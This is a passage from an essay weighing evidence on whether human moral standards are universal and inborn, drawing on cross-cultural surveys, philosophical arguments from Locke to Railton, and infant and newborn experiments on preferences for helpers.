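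Alfano, Cheong and Curry (2024), in *Moral universals*, extended the search to 256 societies by adding the other 196 in the same archive. Reading so much text by hand would have taken too long, so they had a computer count words associated with each of the seven values. They started with words that they and five colleagues suggested, then used a database of related words to find more and removed the mistakes. They again found most of the seven values in most societies and in every region, with minor differences between regions and between ways of getting food. The computer's results matched the earlier hand-coding well enough for them to consider the method valid.

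The larger study makes it less likely that the first 60 societies were unusual. But it relied on counting words, which is a poor way to find counter-examples. The report from Chuuk contains words for stealing and admiring, but a word count can't show that people admired the stealing. The larger study is therefore better evidence of how widely people talk about these values than of whether anyone rejects them.

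### Accidents and intentions

Two societies could condemn the same acts and still disagree about whom to blame for them. Lewis took for granted that blame depends on intent. He said that he was angry with a man who tried to trip him up and failed, but not, except for a moment, with a man who tripped him up by accident. Many psychologists have likewise thought that people everywhere judge an act partly by the reasons behind it.

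For *Small-scale societies exhibit fundamental variation in the role of intentions* (2016), Barrett, Bolyanatz and colleagues asked people in ten societies to judge stories about wrongs such as hitting someone, stealing and poisoning a well. Eight of the societies were small-scale groups of hunter-gatherers, herders or small farmers, and two were Western, one urban and one rural. The wrongdoer's intentions mattered much more in some societies than in others, and in some cases they made no difference.

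According to Medical Xpress (2016), people in all ten societies considered intentions and circumstances, but the two Western societies gave them more weight. Barrett and colleagues suggest that the pattern familiar in large industrial societies may come from fairly recent cultural norms and not from anything built into human moral judgment. The anthropologist Dan Sperber wrote in Cognition and Culture's *How not to combine ethnography and experiments* that he saw many serious weaknesses in the study's theory and methods, but was too disappointed to set them all out.

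*Are some cultures more mind-minded in their moral judgements than others?* describes research by McNamara and colleagues on Yasawa Island in Fiji, where the indigenous iTaukei people have a norm of treating other people's minds as opaque. The iTaukei judged accidental harm more harshly than Indo-Fijians or North Americans did. But when the researchers prompted people to think about a character's thoughts, the iTaukei changed their judgments more than the others. Evidently they could use intentions in a moral judgment, but may not have been in the habit of doing so.

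These differences matter for Lewis's argument because so many quarrels depend on the excuse "I didn't mean to". That excuse relies on a standard about blame, and the other person may give it little weight even if both agree that people should not break each other's pots.

### Manners in 90 societies

Lewis also cited agreement between societies as one reason to class morality with the multiplication table rather than with mere conventions such as the rule of the road, which he said "may differ to any extent". If he was right, conventions about ordinary behaviour should vary much more than moral codes do.

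*Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures* (Eriksson et al., 2025) provides the best evidence on how far moral standards are shared across societies. In the study, 25,422 people in 90 societies rated 150 combinations of 15 behaviours and ten situations, such as kissing at a job interview or laughing out loud in a library, on a six-point scale from extremely inappropriate to extremely appropriate. Most of these rules concern propriety more than morality, since few people would think it immoral to sing on a bus.

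The ratings were very similar around the world, varying far more between situations than between societies. Most behaviour considered rude in one society was also considered rude in others. People also agreed about why a behaviour was objectionable. The researchers divided the societies into those that gave more weight to protecting individuals and those that gave more weight to loyalty, authority and purity. Ratings of how far each behaviour raised concerns about vulgarity were almost identical in the two groups, with a correlation of 0.96. The societies that gave more weight to protecting individuals were more permissive overall but stricter about inconsiderate behaviour.

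The participants were not a representative sample. Researchers recruited them by email, social media and similar means, at least 55 per cent were students, and their average age was 27. Students in Lima and Lagos may agree partly because they watch the same films, and villagers without that shared exposure might agree less. Still, the results weaken Lewis's contrast. If conventions about public behaviour are also much the same everywhere, then finding that a norm is widespread gives little reason to class it with mathematics.

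Eriksson and colleagues also compared their results with ratings other researchers collected between 2000 and 2003. The main comparison used 22 of the 26 societies that were in both surveys. The overall pattern had hardly changed, and the average rating had become more permissive by only 0.03 points. But the changes in particular norms were very consistent across societies. Crying had become more acceptable in all 22 societies and listening to headphones in 21, while flirting had become more acceptable in only four and arguing in only three. The researchers had also expected vulgar behaviour to become more acceptable, but people had become slightly stricter about it.

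Human genes did not change noticeably in those twenty years, so something else, such as shared media or similar changes in daily life, must have moved the norms in the same direction in so many places.

### Fair shares for whom

The wide agreement in these surveys is mostly about general principles, which can leave much undecided in particular cases. Suppose three men hunt and kill a deer. One shot it, another lent him the bow, and the third has six hungry children. All three say they should share the meat fairly, but the first wants a larger share for his skill, the second wants something for the loan of his bow, and the third wants the meat to go where people need it most. They cannot settle this disagreement by appealing to fairness.

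In another comment on Curry and colleagues' paper, Kristopher Smith and Robert Kurzban describe an experiment in which two people earned a sum of money together, with one doing three times as much work as the other. The player who did more work thought it fairer to divide the money in proportion to the work, while the other thought it fairer to split it equally. Each preferred the division that gave them more money. They presumably came from similar backgrounds, so even people with similar upbringings can agree on a principle and disagree about what it requires.

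Shared principles also leave open whom they protect. Lewis's appendix includes a report that an Australian Aboriginal man who found and marked a honey tree could leave it as long as he liked, and it would be safe from his own tribesmen. The report does not cover people outside the tribe. Curry and colleagues likewise included not stealing "from your group at least" in their instructions for identifying respect for property. They found considerable variation in who could own what, and in some places people could own other people. A slave-owner and an abolitionist might both condemn theft, but the abolitionist would consider owning slaves a form of theft.

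People who agree about what they owe each person may still disagree about which duty comes first. The philosopher David Wong, also commenting on the paper, contrasts two Chinese thinkers. Confucius said that a son should not report his father for stealing a sheep. Xunzi, a later Confucian, said that a son should follow what is right rather than his father when the two conflict. Curry and colleagues had the impression that societies rank the same values differently, some putting family before the wider group and others the reverse, but could not measure this.

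Other researchers have found direct evidence that societies emphasize different moral standards. *Unearthing the Foundations* describes a study that showed pictures of moral violations to people in three non-industrial populations, the Hadza, the Datoga and the Iraqw. Hadza hunter-gatherers and Datoga herders were more sensitive than Americans to violations of purity and less sensitive to violations of care. In the three populations, responses also did not consistently group into the five categories the researchers were testing, which included care, fairness and purity.

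Lewis could reply that all these people are still arguing about how to apply the same law, and he would be partly right. The hunters' shared principle rules out "I should have all of it because I want it", and a society that accepted that answer would be very unlike ours. But although a principle as general as "share fairly" gives people a common standard to argue from, it is often too general to settle their disagreement.

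### Three ways to explain the agreement

There are at least three possible explanations for the shared principles. The principles themselves may be innate. Societies may have inherited them from common ancestors or borrowed them from neighbours. Or separate societies may have found the same solutions to the same problems, since any group whose members steal from one another and abandon their children will have difficulty staying together.

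Shared moral standards could be both innate and learned. Natural selection might have solved some problems of cooperation by giving people inborn preferences, such as a readiness to help relatives. Morality-as-cooperation allows for such preferences and for solutions that people invented and taught. Alfano and colleagues state that their theory does not depend on whether innate sentiments, cultural norms or institutions solve these problems. Curry and colleagues suspect that several inborn adaptations are involved, but they add this as a further hypothesis. The agreement they found in 60 societies would be much the same if that hypothesis were false.

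The possibilities do make different predictions, though:

- If societies inherited or borrowed a norm, it should follow history. Societies with related languages or long contact should resemble one another most, and should share arbitrary details as well as useful principles.
- If societies solved the same problem separately, the norm should follow the problem. Distant peoples who live in similar ways should have similar norms, and a norm should weaken where the problem is rare.
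- If the content is innate, children should develop it without being taught, and it should be difficult to replace by teaching the opposite. Here the most useful evidence comes from infants, and from whether children in different societies start out alike and grow apart.

Societies may share a norm because they inherited it from a common source or borrowed it from each other, a difficulty anthropologists call Galton's problem. If one village splits into ten and all ten forbid theft, they are closer to one piece of evidence than to ten. Curry and colleagues drew their 60 societies from a sample designed to reduce this problem, but they acknowledge that it does not remove it. Eriksson and colleagues instead adjusted their analysis for how close societies were in geography and language. Their explanation of why norms differ held up, but the adjustment did not test where the shared norms came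 from. No sample of living societies can rule out the possibility that a shared norm existed before humans spread across the world.

Researchers could separate borrowing from independent solutions by comparing neighbouring societies that live differently with distant societies that live alike. If cattle herders in East Africa and Central Asia had similar rules about theft and revenge, but the farmers next door to each did not, borrowing would be a poor explanation for the similarity. Alfano and colleagues found minor moral differences between societies that get their food in different ways, which hints at independent solutions. But neighbours often get their food in the same way, so borrowing could produce those differences too.

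Universality on its own is weak evidence that a norm is innate, as Prinz's examples of fire and clothing suggest. The evidence is stronger when the norm would be unlikely to become universal if people learned only from experience and from one another. Such learning could explain a universal rule against stealing from one's neighbours, but a useless and very specific rule found in every isolated society would be hard to explain without something inborn.

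The seven behaviours that Curry and colleagues studied are some of the least informative for deciding whether moral standards are innate or learned. The researchers chose them because they help people cooperate, and societies might be expected to discover them for the same reason. Bloom's comment suggests better candidates. He thinks that people everywhere care about what happens to the dead and about sexual conduct that has no obvious effect on cooperation. He sees much sexual morality as an accidental result of disgust, which evolved for other purposes. If he is right, an inborn feeling, rather than an inborn rule, has shaped these norms. Curry and colleagues reply that corpses can spread disease and that many sexual norms may turn out to serve cooperation. Because the disagreement is about how useful the norms are, finding them in more societies would not settle it.

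Variation across societies does not prove that moral standards are learned. A trait can be innate without being universal. For example, many adults can digest milk because of genes they inherited, and many others cannot. People can also have an inborn tendency that local norms strengthen or suppress. The variation that Barrett and colleagues found is strong evidence against the view that all people give intentions the same weight. But children everywhere may still begin with some tendency to excuse accidents, which most societies encourage and a few teach them to ignore.

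## The argument that experience is too thin to teach morality

A survey of adults cannot show how much of a shared norm they learned as children. To find out, we would have to ask what experience a child needs to learn the norm, and whether children have that experience. Philosophers came to this question slowly, through an older argument about what people agree on.

In *An essay concerning human understanding* (1690), the English philosopher John Locke attacked the idea that God or nature had written moral principles on every mind. He pointed out that the Greeks and Romans left unwanted babies outdoors to die, and hardly anyone condemned them. Locke accepted that people often break rules they believe in, so a few cruel parents would not have disproved innate principles. But he thought a whole society could not openly allow what every member knew to be wrong. Some of his other examples are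 unreliable travellers' tales about peoples who ate their own children, but his argument needs only one real case.

Locke made an exception for rules that are "absolutely necessary to hold society together". Most of the behaviour that Curry and colleagues found people approving of would fall under it, so their survey is weaker evidence against him than it first appears. He thought people approve of such rules because they are useful. In his example, highwaymen deal fairly with one another because their gang would otherwise break up, but they still rob the next honest man they meet.

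Locke also noticed that people can sensibly ask for the reason behind any moral rule. If you ask why we should keep our promises, a Christian will say that God requires it, and a follower of Thomas Hobbes will say that the state will punish us if we don't. Locke thought an innate principle would need no reason. This is a weaker argument, because a belief could be inborn and still be open to question. Someone who ducks when an object looms towards him can still ask whether it was dangerous.

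Locke's best point may be his explanation of why learned principles feel innate. Nurses and parents teach them before a child's memory begins, and everyone else confirms them later. As an adult, he cannot remember a time when he didn't hold them, so he concludes that he was born with them. If this is right, decent behaviour would have seemed obvious to Lewis wherever he had learned it.

Locke granted that people are born wanting happiness and disliking misery, so he did not think the mind was completely blank. These desires make some experiences rewarding from birth, but they are not innate knowledge. He also believed that people could discover a moral law by reasoning, and did not regard morality as only custom.

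The German philosopher Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz answered John Locke point by point in a dialogue finished around 1704 and published in 1765. Leibniz argued that innate knowledge need not be apparent at birth, and that people can learn something that is innate. Everyone has to learn arithmetic, but he thought its truths were already in us and could be found by careful thought. He compared the mind to a block of marble whose veins outline a shape before the sculptor starts work. He thought moral knowledge was innate in the same way. He also thought people have instincts, such as love for their children, that lead them to do part of what reason requires before they have reasoned about it.

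Locke had cited societies that abandoned babies as evidence against innate moral principles. Leibniz replied that passion and custom can hide an innate truth without destroying it. He said that if geometry conflicted with our desires as often as morality does, people would dispute Euclid's proofs too.

This reply makes Leibniz's view very hard to refute, because almost nothing people do will count against innate truths that can go unnoticed, need teaching and be hidden by bad customs. Locke had seen the problem, and argued that principles which custom can corrupt ought to be clearest in young children. Leibniz answered that children are too busy with their bodily needs to notice them. Still, his comparison of the mind to veined marble suggests a better test than either man carried out. If the mind is predisposed to some moral rules, children should learn those rules from much less evidence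 than others.

### The analogy with grammar

The linguist Noam Chomsky made an argument of this kind about language. English-speaking children learn to turn "The dog is hungry" into "Is the dog hungry?" Moving the first "is" to the front works here, but it would turn "The dog that is barking is hungry" into "Is the dog that barking is hungry?", a mistake children hardly ever make. The correct rule depends on the sentence's structure, and Chomsky thought children hear too few long questions to work it out from examples. He concluded that they are born ready to look for rules based on structure.

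Marc Hauser, Liane Young and Fiery Cushman apply the same reasoning to morality in *Reviving Rawls's linguistic analogy*. They find the idea of something like a moral grammar in Adam Smith and John Rawls, and credit Gilbert Harman, Susan Dwyer and John Mikhail with defending it more recently. The argument from poverty of the stimulus then goes like this:

1. Children come to make moral judgments that follow a certain rule.
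2. To learn that rule by domain-general learning, which serves many purposes and is not specialised for morality, they would need evidence of a certain kind.
3. They do not get that evidence.
4. So they do not learn the rule by domain-general learning alone.
5. So they are born with something specific to morality, either the rule itself or a mechanism that favours it.

The fourth step follows from the first three, but the fifth does not follow from the fourth, because whatever makes up for the missing evidence could be inborn without being specific to morality. For example, an inborn readiness to work out what other people intend would help a child learn language and games as well as right and wrong.

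Mikhail, a legal scholar, defends the argument in *The Poverty of the Moral Stimulus* (2008), a reply to an essay by Chandra Sripada. He thinks Sripada underestimates what children have to learn. Ordinary teaching might explain how children learn a list of instructions such as "share your toys". But Mikhail says that even young children's judgments resemble a developed legal code, with abstract theories of crime, contract and responsibility, and that children could not have learned so much from instruction or imitation.

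### Means and side effects

The best-known example concerns a distinction that few people remember being taught. In one story, a runaway train is about to kill five men, and a bystander can flip a switch to send it down a side track, where it will kill one man. In another, the bystander can stop the train only by throwing a man off a footbridge into its path, again killing one man to save five.

Mikhail and colleagues put these cases to 40 people. His lecture slides, *Machine Learning and Human Cognition* (2017), report that people were far more willing to permit throwing the switch than throwing the man, a difference much too large to be due to chance. Some could not explain their answers, and one wrote, "I don't know why I chose differently in the second scenario".

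Mikhail's explanation depends on the order of events. In the footbridge case, the train hits the man first, and the collision saves the five. In the switch case, the five are safe as soon as the train turns, before it hits the man, and they would be safe even if he weren't there. So the collision is a means in the footbridge case and a side effect in the switch case. Mikhail thinks people unconsciously make this distinction and object more strongly to harm used as a means. Philosophers call a principle of this kind the doctrine of double effect. In his slides, Mikhail identifies the same pattern in many areas of law, including the laws of war and assisted suicide.

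People's failure to explain their answers is poor evidence that they never learned the distinction. Most cyclists cannot explain how they stay upright. And although few parents teach the distinction in words, children probably come across examples of it all the time. A boy who knocks his sister over to get to the swing will be in more trouble than a boy who runs to the swing first, knowing that she will cry. The first boy used the harm to get what he wanted, and the second only expected it. (Of course, children could learn something simpler from this, such as "don't knock people over", and that would also tell them not to throw the man off the bridge.)

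Dwyer argued that children learn to tell moral rules from conventions without being taught. Prinz replies that adults react differently when a child breaks one or the other, so children have plenty of evidence for the distinction. The philosopher Kim Sterelny, in *Moral Nativism* (2010), goes further and argues that no version of the poverty argument works for morality. He says that adults organise children's surroundings in ways that help them learn norms, and that a grammar-like faculty would leave little role for explicit moral judgment. This is an important difference from grammar, because nearly all parents can say something about why hitting is wrong, while few can explain what is wrong with "Is the dog that barking is hungry?"

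### Railton's students

The philosopher Peter Railton (2017), in *Moral Learning*, thinks the poverty argument overlooks how much a child must learn before any inborn moral rule could be useful. A rule against harming people as a means does not help a child who cannot yet recognise harm or tell an intention from an accident. Children have to learn these distinctions from messy experience with very little instruction. Railton suggests that if they can do so through general learning, they may be able to learn moral rules the same way.

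He adds that artificial neural networks with fairly general learning methods have solved problems that once seemed to need purpose-built designs. Language models have since learned to write grammatical sentences, but from far more words than any child hears, so their success does not show that a child's experience would be enough.

Railton also gave his introductory ethics students a wider range of cases, and they voted anonymously with handheld devices. In Loop, the side track curves back towards the five workers, and only the body of a man standing on it will stop the trolley. In Beckon, you wave a man onto the track so that the trolley hits him and stops. In Wave, you signal to five workers to step off the track, knowing that a sixth person will see you and step into danger. In Bus, you push a bystander onto a suicide bomber who is about to board. For most cases he also asked students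 whether learning that a friend or roommate had done this would make them trust that person more or less. Between 33 and 45 students answered each question in the table.

| Case | Is the one person a means? | Should do it | Would trust the friend more | Would trust the friend less |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switch | No | 85% | 26% | 18% |
| Wave | No | 87% | 20% | 13% |
| Footbridge | Yes | 41% | 0% | 79% |
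| Beckon | Yes | 42% | 0% | 79% |
| Loop | Yes | 90% | Not given | Not given |
| Bus | Yes | 70% | 41% | 20% |

A rule against using people as a means fits the first four cases but not Loop or Bus. Cushman has suggested a simpler explanation, that pushing feels wrong because people spend a lifetime seeing violent shoves turn out badly. This fits Footbridge and Loop, but not the students' objection to beckoning, which involves no force, or their approval of pushing the man onto the bomber.

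Railton thinks the students were judging what sort of person would do such a thing. Someone who could calmly lure a stranger onto a railway line seems callous, while someone who acts quickly against a bomber may seem brave. Although 41 per cent of the students had said they should push the man off the footbridge, none said they would trust a friend more for doing it, so they were not simply distrusting anyone they disagreed with. If Railton is right, people could learn the pattern from years of finding out whom to trust, without a moral grammar.

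These were informal class polls, as Railton says, and the students could see how their classmates had voted. The polls also can't show where the students' sense of what a callous person is like came from. A defender of moral grammar could add exceptions to the rule about means until it fitted all six cases. A more complicated rule would be harder for a child to learn, which would help the case for nativism (the view that the capacity is partly inborn), but we would then need better evidence that people follow the rule.

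### Learning from what nobody condemns

The philosopher Shaun Nichols and his colleagues have a more mathematical reply. *Rethinking Norm Psychology* (Heyes, 2023) describes how they used statistical models and experiments to show that domain-general learning could produce some surprisingly complicated features of morality. For example, people tend to interpret a rule as forbidding certain acts, rather than forbidding an outcome regardless of its cause.

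Suppose a child is trying to work out a rule about toys on the stairs. The narrow rule is "don't put toys on the stairs". The wide rule is "don't put toys on the stairs or leave them there", which a child would also break by walking past someone else's toy. The child only ever hears people told off for putting toys there, never for walking past them.

All five scoldings fit both rules. But if the wide rule were correct, and half of all breaches consisted of walking past a toy, about half the scoldings should be for that. The chance that all five would be for putting a toy there is (½)⁵, or 1 in 32, under the wide rule, and 100 per cent under the narrow rule. Each scolding therefore doubles the odds in favour of the narrow rule, and a child who began by thinking the two rules equally likely should now be 97 per cent confident in the narrow one.

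The table gives the probability of the narrow rule under different starting assumptions.

| Tellings-off, all for putting toys there | Rules equally likely at first | Narrow rule only 10% likely at first | Equally likely, but only a fifth of breaches would be walking past |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 10% | 50% |
| 1 | 67% | 18% | 56% |
| 3 | 89% | 47% | 66% |
| 5 | 97% | 78% | 75% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

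Ten examples make the narrow rule much more likely in every column, even though nobody has told the child that walking past is allowed. This answers a common form of the poverty argument, that children cannot learn where a rule stops unless someone corrects them for applying it too widely.

The calculation assumes that adults tell children off for a fair sample of breaches. Adults may not notice when a child walks past a toy, because there is little to see. A child who trusted the sample would still learn the narrow rule and might pass it on. The next generation could then think that behavior adults had overlooked was allowed.

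To think of both rules, the child must also already understand the difference between doing something and letting it happen. As Heyes points out, Nichols assumes that children inherit concepts such as agent, intention and cause. His account therefore treats much of the mind as innate, but nothing specifically moral. A child could learn by the same reasoning to treat harm used as a means differently from harm caused as a side effect, if adults mostly condemned the first and mostly tolerated the second.

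### Inborn machinery and learned norms

A nativist can accept nearly all of this and still think something about morality is inborn. Sripada and Stich (2012) take this position in *A Framework for the Psychology of Norms*, a chapter first published in 2006. Their model, described earlier, combines learned norms with inborn machinery.

A girl at a family meal might see her uncle start eating before her grandmother and everyone glare at him. From the glares, her acquisition mechanism infers a norm, perhaps "nobody eats before grandmother", and her execution mechanism stores it. At the next meal she wants to wait, and not only to avoid being glared at. If her brother picks up his fork too soon, she is annoyed and wants him punished.

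Heyes sorts the evidence for this machinery into four kinds: norms are universal, they are important, children acquire them early, and people follow and enforce them for their own sake.

On universality, Sripada and Stich add that there is no sign that norms spread recently from one place. The content of norms varies widely. The Semai of Malaysia forbid even insults, while the Yanomamö of South America admire displays of fighting spirit. Sripada and Stich also warn against counting "murder is wrong" as a universal norm, since "murder" roughly means killing that is not permitted. Their argument needs only for every society to have norms of some kind. Heyes replies that separate societies could have arrived at norms without special machinery, and Prinz makes much the same point about fire and clothing.

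Norms also govern food, sex and status, which affect how many children people have, so natural selection could have shaped how people deal with norms. But the importance of an ability is weak evidence that it is inborn. Reading is important, yet writing is too recent for anyone to have inherited machinery specifically for it. Heyes adds that natural selection might have made only small changes to abilities that other animals already have.

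Sripada and Stich report that children between three and five know some norms and can distinguish them from other social rules. In a study of 15 small-scale societies, much of the variation in fairness found among adults was already present by age nine. This is consistent with a mechanism that starts working early, but children could also have learned the local norms in those nine years. Heyes objects that Sripada and Stich never ask whether younger children have heard enough to learn norms through general learning processes. Adults reveal a great deal about norms through angry reactions and casual remarks, even when they are not trying to teach.

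The most striking evidence concerns motives. Sripada and Stich describe an experiment by Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter in which 240 people played a game in groups of four. Each player received 20 units of money and could keep them or invest them in a group project, which paid every member 0.4 units for each unit invested. If everyone invested everything, each would get 32 units. If one player kept all 20 while the others invested everything, that player would get 44 and the others 24. In one version, players could then pay one unit to take three away from somebody else. The groups changed after every round and players were anonymous, so punishing a selfish player could not make that player more generous to the punisher later. Even so, 84 per cent of people punished someone at least once in six rounds, and 34 per cent did so at least five times.

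Selfish calculation explains this poorly, but people could have learned to dislike cheats in ordinary life, where they do meet the same people again, and carried that feeling into the laboratory. They also knew that an experimenter would see what they did. Heyes cites experiments in more natural settings, in which people in Western countries seldom paid to punish someone for wronging a stranger when nobody was watching. She accepts that people want to punish for its own sake, but doesn't think a psychological mechanism specialised for norms is needed to explain it.

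Some evidence also counts against the acquisition mechanism, which is supposed to pick out what people require rather than what they merely do. Researchers told children aged 4 to 13 that a group usually listened to a certain kind of music. The children disapproved of a member who listened to something else, and some said it was "not allowed", though nobody had told them of any rule. A mechanism for detecting norms might sometimes make this mistake, but Heyes notes that adults also tend to treat what is common as right, and general learning about what is usual would explain both.

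### Testing whether experience is too poor

Heyes proposes testing whether a child's surroundings contain enough usable information to explain how an ability develops. She calls too little information "poverty" and enough "wealth". Poverty suggests that the child inherits something through genes, while wealth suggests learning. If the evidence points to learning, she then asks whether children could have learned by themselves, as many animals do, or needed to learn what other people already knew.

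Researchers can look for poverty or wealth in four kinds of variation:

- **Between ages.** If children excuse accidents before they have had much chance to see anyone else do it, that suggests something inborn. If they start only after hearing a lot of talk about what people meant to do, it suggests learning.
- **Between individuals or groups in one society.** Children whose parents often discuss intentions might excuse accidents sooner than other children. If the amount of discussion made no difference, learning from it would be a less likely explanation.
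- **Between societies.** The iTaukei's harsher judgments of accidents are what we would expect if people learn how much weight to give intentions.
- **Between species.** Dominant chimpanzees punish others who steal their food. If chimpanzees had the same chances as children to learn a norm and still failed to learn it, people would probably have inherited something extra, though it might be better general learning.

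A nativist might expect children in different societies to begin excusing accidents at about the same age, while someone who thinks children learn to do this from conversation should expect the age to vary with how people talk to them. Experiments with infants matter to this dispute mainly because babies have had so little time to learn.

As Heyes notes in *Rethinking Norm Psychology in Good Company* (2023), none of the commentators on Heyes's article challenged the test, and three praised it. Sterelny did question whether people have any special way of thinking about norms, inborn or learned, since they may just use ordinary reasoning to think about a special subject.

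To claim that experience is too thin to teach a norm, a researcher has to know both what children hear and how well they learn from it. A child who notices that nobody gets into trouble for walking past a toy can learn the narrow rule from a few scoldings, while a child who pays attention only to what adults condemn could hear a thousand and still not know which rule was right. Evidence that children hear enough to learn a norm shows only that they could have learned it, since they might have developed it anyway.

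## What newborns, infants and children show

Babies cannot answer questions about right and wrong, so psychologists looking for signs of inborn morality show them simple scenes and record what the babies reach for or how long they look.

### The hill experiment

Kiley Hamlin, Karen Wynn and Paul Bloom started this line of research with an experiment they published in 2007. Hamlin (2015) describes the experiment in *The case for social evaluation in preverbal infants*. A puppet called the Climber tried and failed to get up a steep hill. Then a Helper bumped it up the hill, or a Hinderer bumped it down. Infants watched these events repeatedly until their attention dropped, and then could choose between the Helper and the Hinderer. Both six- and ten-month-olds tended to reach for the Helper.

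The Helper had done nothing for the infants, so they seemed to be choosing between two strangers based on how each had treated a third. That looks much like the beginning of morality.

Other researchers suggested that the infants were simply drawn to whichever character they associated with the Climber bouncing. Hamlin tested this by setting the bouncing against a social cue, and concluded that the infants' preference depended on whether the Climber gazed towards its goal rather than on the bouncing. This would make sense if the infants had to understand that the Climber wanted to reach the top before they could see the Helper as helping.

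But several laboratories could not reproduce the preference. In a version of the experiment in which a puppet tries to open a box, 75 per cent of nine-month-olds had originally chosen the helper. Salvadori, Blazsekova and colleagues (2015), in *Probing the Strength of Infants' Preference for Helpers over Hinderers*, tried twice to repeat this result and failed both times. Schlingloff, Csibra and Tatone (2020), in *Do 15-month-old infants prefer helpers?*, repeated the hill experiment with detailed advice from Hamlin on procedure. Sixteen of their 32 infants reached for the helper, the number expected by chance.

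The largest test came from ManyBabies, a project in which many laboratories run the same experiment. Lucca and colleagues (2025), in *Infants’ Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers*, tested 1,018 infants aged between 5.5 and 10.5 months in 37 laboratories on five continents, and analysed data from 567 of them. Some infants saw the usual story, while others saw a non-social version in which the characters pushed an inanimate object up or down the hill. In the social version, 49.34 per cent chose the Helper, and in the non-social version, 55.85 per cent chose the character that pushed the object up. These figures did not differ significantly from chance or from each other.

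The journal published a correction to Lucca and colleagues' article later in 2025. The University of Amsterdam's record of the article notes the correction and gives the figures above.

If about half of the 567 infants saw the social version, chance could easily shift the result by six percentage points in either direction. The result is therefore compatible with a slight preference for the Helper, but not with one close to 75 per cent. The researchers excluded many infants, but this could have hidden a strong preference only if those infants had favoured the Helper much more than the rest did. Lucca and colleagues conclude that the preference is weaker than earlier studies suggested, develops later, or does not exist.

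### Five-day-old babies

In the same year, Hamlin and three Italian colleagues reported a preference in much younger babies (Geraci, Surian and colleagues, 2025, *Human newborns spontaneously attend to prosocial interactions*). They tested 90 newborns, on average five days old, at a hospital in Catania. Each baby sat on a parent's lap, 30 centimetres from a screen, and saw two looping videos side by side for up to a minute. The researchers then swapped the videos' positions and showed them again.

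The videos showed plain grey balls without faces. In the first experiment, one ball approached another or backed away from it. In the second, a ball twice started up a slope and slid back, and another ball pushed it to the top or the bottom. In the non-social control, the ball being approached or pushed never moved by itself, so there was nobody to help. Adults who watched the social videos nearly always described them in terms such as helping or avoiding, but only 10 per cent described the control videos this way.

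The table gives the average looking time over both showings. "Friendly" means approaching or helping, and "unfriendly" means avoiding or hindering. In the control, the words refer only to the matching movements.

| Experiment | Friendly video | Unfriendly video | Newborns who looked longer at the friendly one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: approaching or avoiding | 44.5 seconds | 25.1 seconds | 14 of 18 |
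| 1: non-social control | 30.6 seconds | 30.8 seconds | 8 of 18 |
| 2: helping or hindering | 45.6 seconds | 30.1 seconds | 14 of 18 |
| 2: non-social control | 31.6 seconds | 37.5 seconds | 6 of 18 |
| 3: helping or hindering again | 45.2 seconds | 28.2 seconds | 14 of 18 |

The researchers preregistered the third experiment, a replication, by publishing their plan before they collected the data. They also hoped to repeat the control, but Geraci was moving to another university and lost access to newborns before they could.

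Across the second and third experiments, 28 of 36 newborns looked longer at helping than at hindering. If babies were equally likely to favour either video, a split at least this uneven would occur only about once in 800 attempts, so the difference is probably not due to chance. We can be less sure that it depends on the social content of the videos, because the evidence for that in the helping and hindering comparison comes from a single control group of 18.

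In the first showing, newborns in the control group looked at the ball pushing an object down for 22.8 seconds and at the ball pushing one up for only 12.9. The difference disappeared in the second showing. Babies who simply liked upward movement would have looked longer at the upward push, so the control rules out that explanation. But it also shows that movement alone can hold a newborn's attention.

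Geraci and colleagues argue that five-day-old babies are very unlikely to have learned the difference between helping and hindering. This seems right, because babies can learn sounds and tastes in the womb, but not what it looks like when one ball pushes another up a slope. Newborns therefore provide much stronger evidence than three-year-olds could that experience is too limited to explain a response.

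### How both results could be true

The newborns and the older infants had different tasks. A newborn only had to look at one of two videos as they played. An infant in the hill experiment had to remember which character had helped, recognise it and reach for it. Babies might find helping more interesting to watch from birth but still not use what they saw to choose between characters at eight months.

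*Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers* (Woo, Tsang and Hamlin, 2026) provides some support for this explanation. Infants watched puppet shows over Zoom in which a puppet lost its ball and another puppet either returned it or took it away. They then looked longer at the helper than at the hinderer, although they had to remember who had done what. This suggests that looking may be a more sensitive measure than reaching, or that infants understand the lost-ball scenario more easily than the hill scenario.

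But the preference was fragile. Woo and colleagues next had a puppet behave the same way four times and then do the opposite once. Infants favoured the more helpful puppet in one of the planned analyses but not in others. When the inconsistent action came first, they showed no preference. An adult who saw someone return a ball four times and keep it once would probably still think them fairly helpful. The people around a baby are rarely completely consistent, so a preference that disappears after one exception would be of limited use in choosing whom to trust.

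The newborn result may also be wrong, or may come from some feature of these particular videos. One team ran all three experiments in one hospital, and all the babies were white and had Italian parents. Woo and colleagues cite meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies, and which still find that infants prefer helpful characters when failed replications are counted. A meta-analysis can still overestimate an effect if researchers are less likely to publish failures. Lucca and colleagues' study is better evidence about the hill experiment because they fixed the method in advance and tested far more infants. An independent team still needs to repeat the newborn result, with the control.

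### Looking, preferring and judging

UBC Psychology's *Kindness counts*, a news release about the newborn study, ends by saying that most babies are "rooting for the good guys". This goes well beyond what the researchers measured, which was where babies looked.

People may look longer at something because they like it, or because they find it puzzling, frightening or easy to follow. Woo and colleagues used looking time in two ways in the same set of experiments. When infants looked longer at one of two puppets, the researchers took this as a preference. They also checked whether infants looked longer when a puppet changed its behaviour, a possible sign of surprise, but the infants did not seem surprised. Both uses are standard, but we cannot determine which interpretation is right from looking time alone. Newborns might look longer at helping because they enjoy it, or because two balls moving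 in harmony are easier to follow.

Even if babies do prefer helpers, that preference would not be a moral judgment. Someone may prefer a friend who buys the drinks to one who never does, without thinking that the second friend has broken a rule. Babies depend on other people for everything, so they have good reason to like helpful ones. To show that babies have a moral standard, researchers would need evidence that babies think the hinderer ought to have behaved differently, and it is hard to see how a looking test could provide that.

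Geraci and colleagues caution that newborns may be responding to social features of the videos, such as one ball acting in line with another, rather than to anything moral. They also suggest that the visual system may produce much of this response, since parts of the adult brain that process vision seem to distinguish helping from hindering. They cite a study suggesting that newly hatched chicks with no relevant visual experience may avoid an aggressor more than its victim. Few people would say that chicks have moral standards, so an inborn response to aggression can apparently exist without them.

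If the newborn result holds up, it fits innate reward better than innate content. A baby who finds friendly interaction pleasant to watch will watch it more and have more chances to learn from it. Geraci and colleagues also mention a finding that may be a clearer example: newborns become more distressed when they hear another newborn cry than when they hear a recording of their own cry. An inborn dislike of other people's distress could make it easier to teach a child not to hit, though it contains no rule against hitting.

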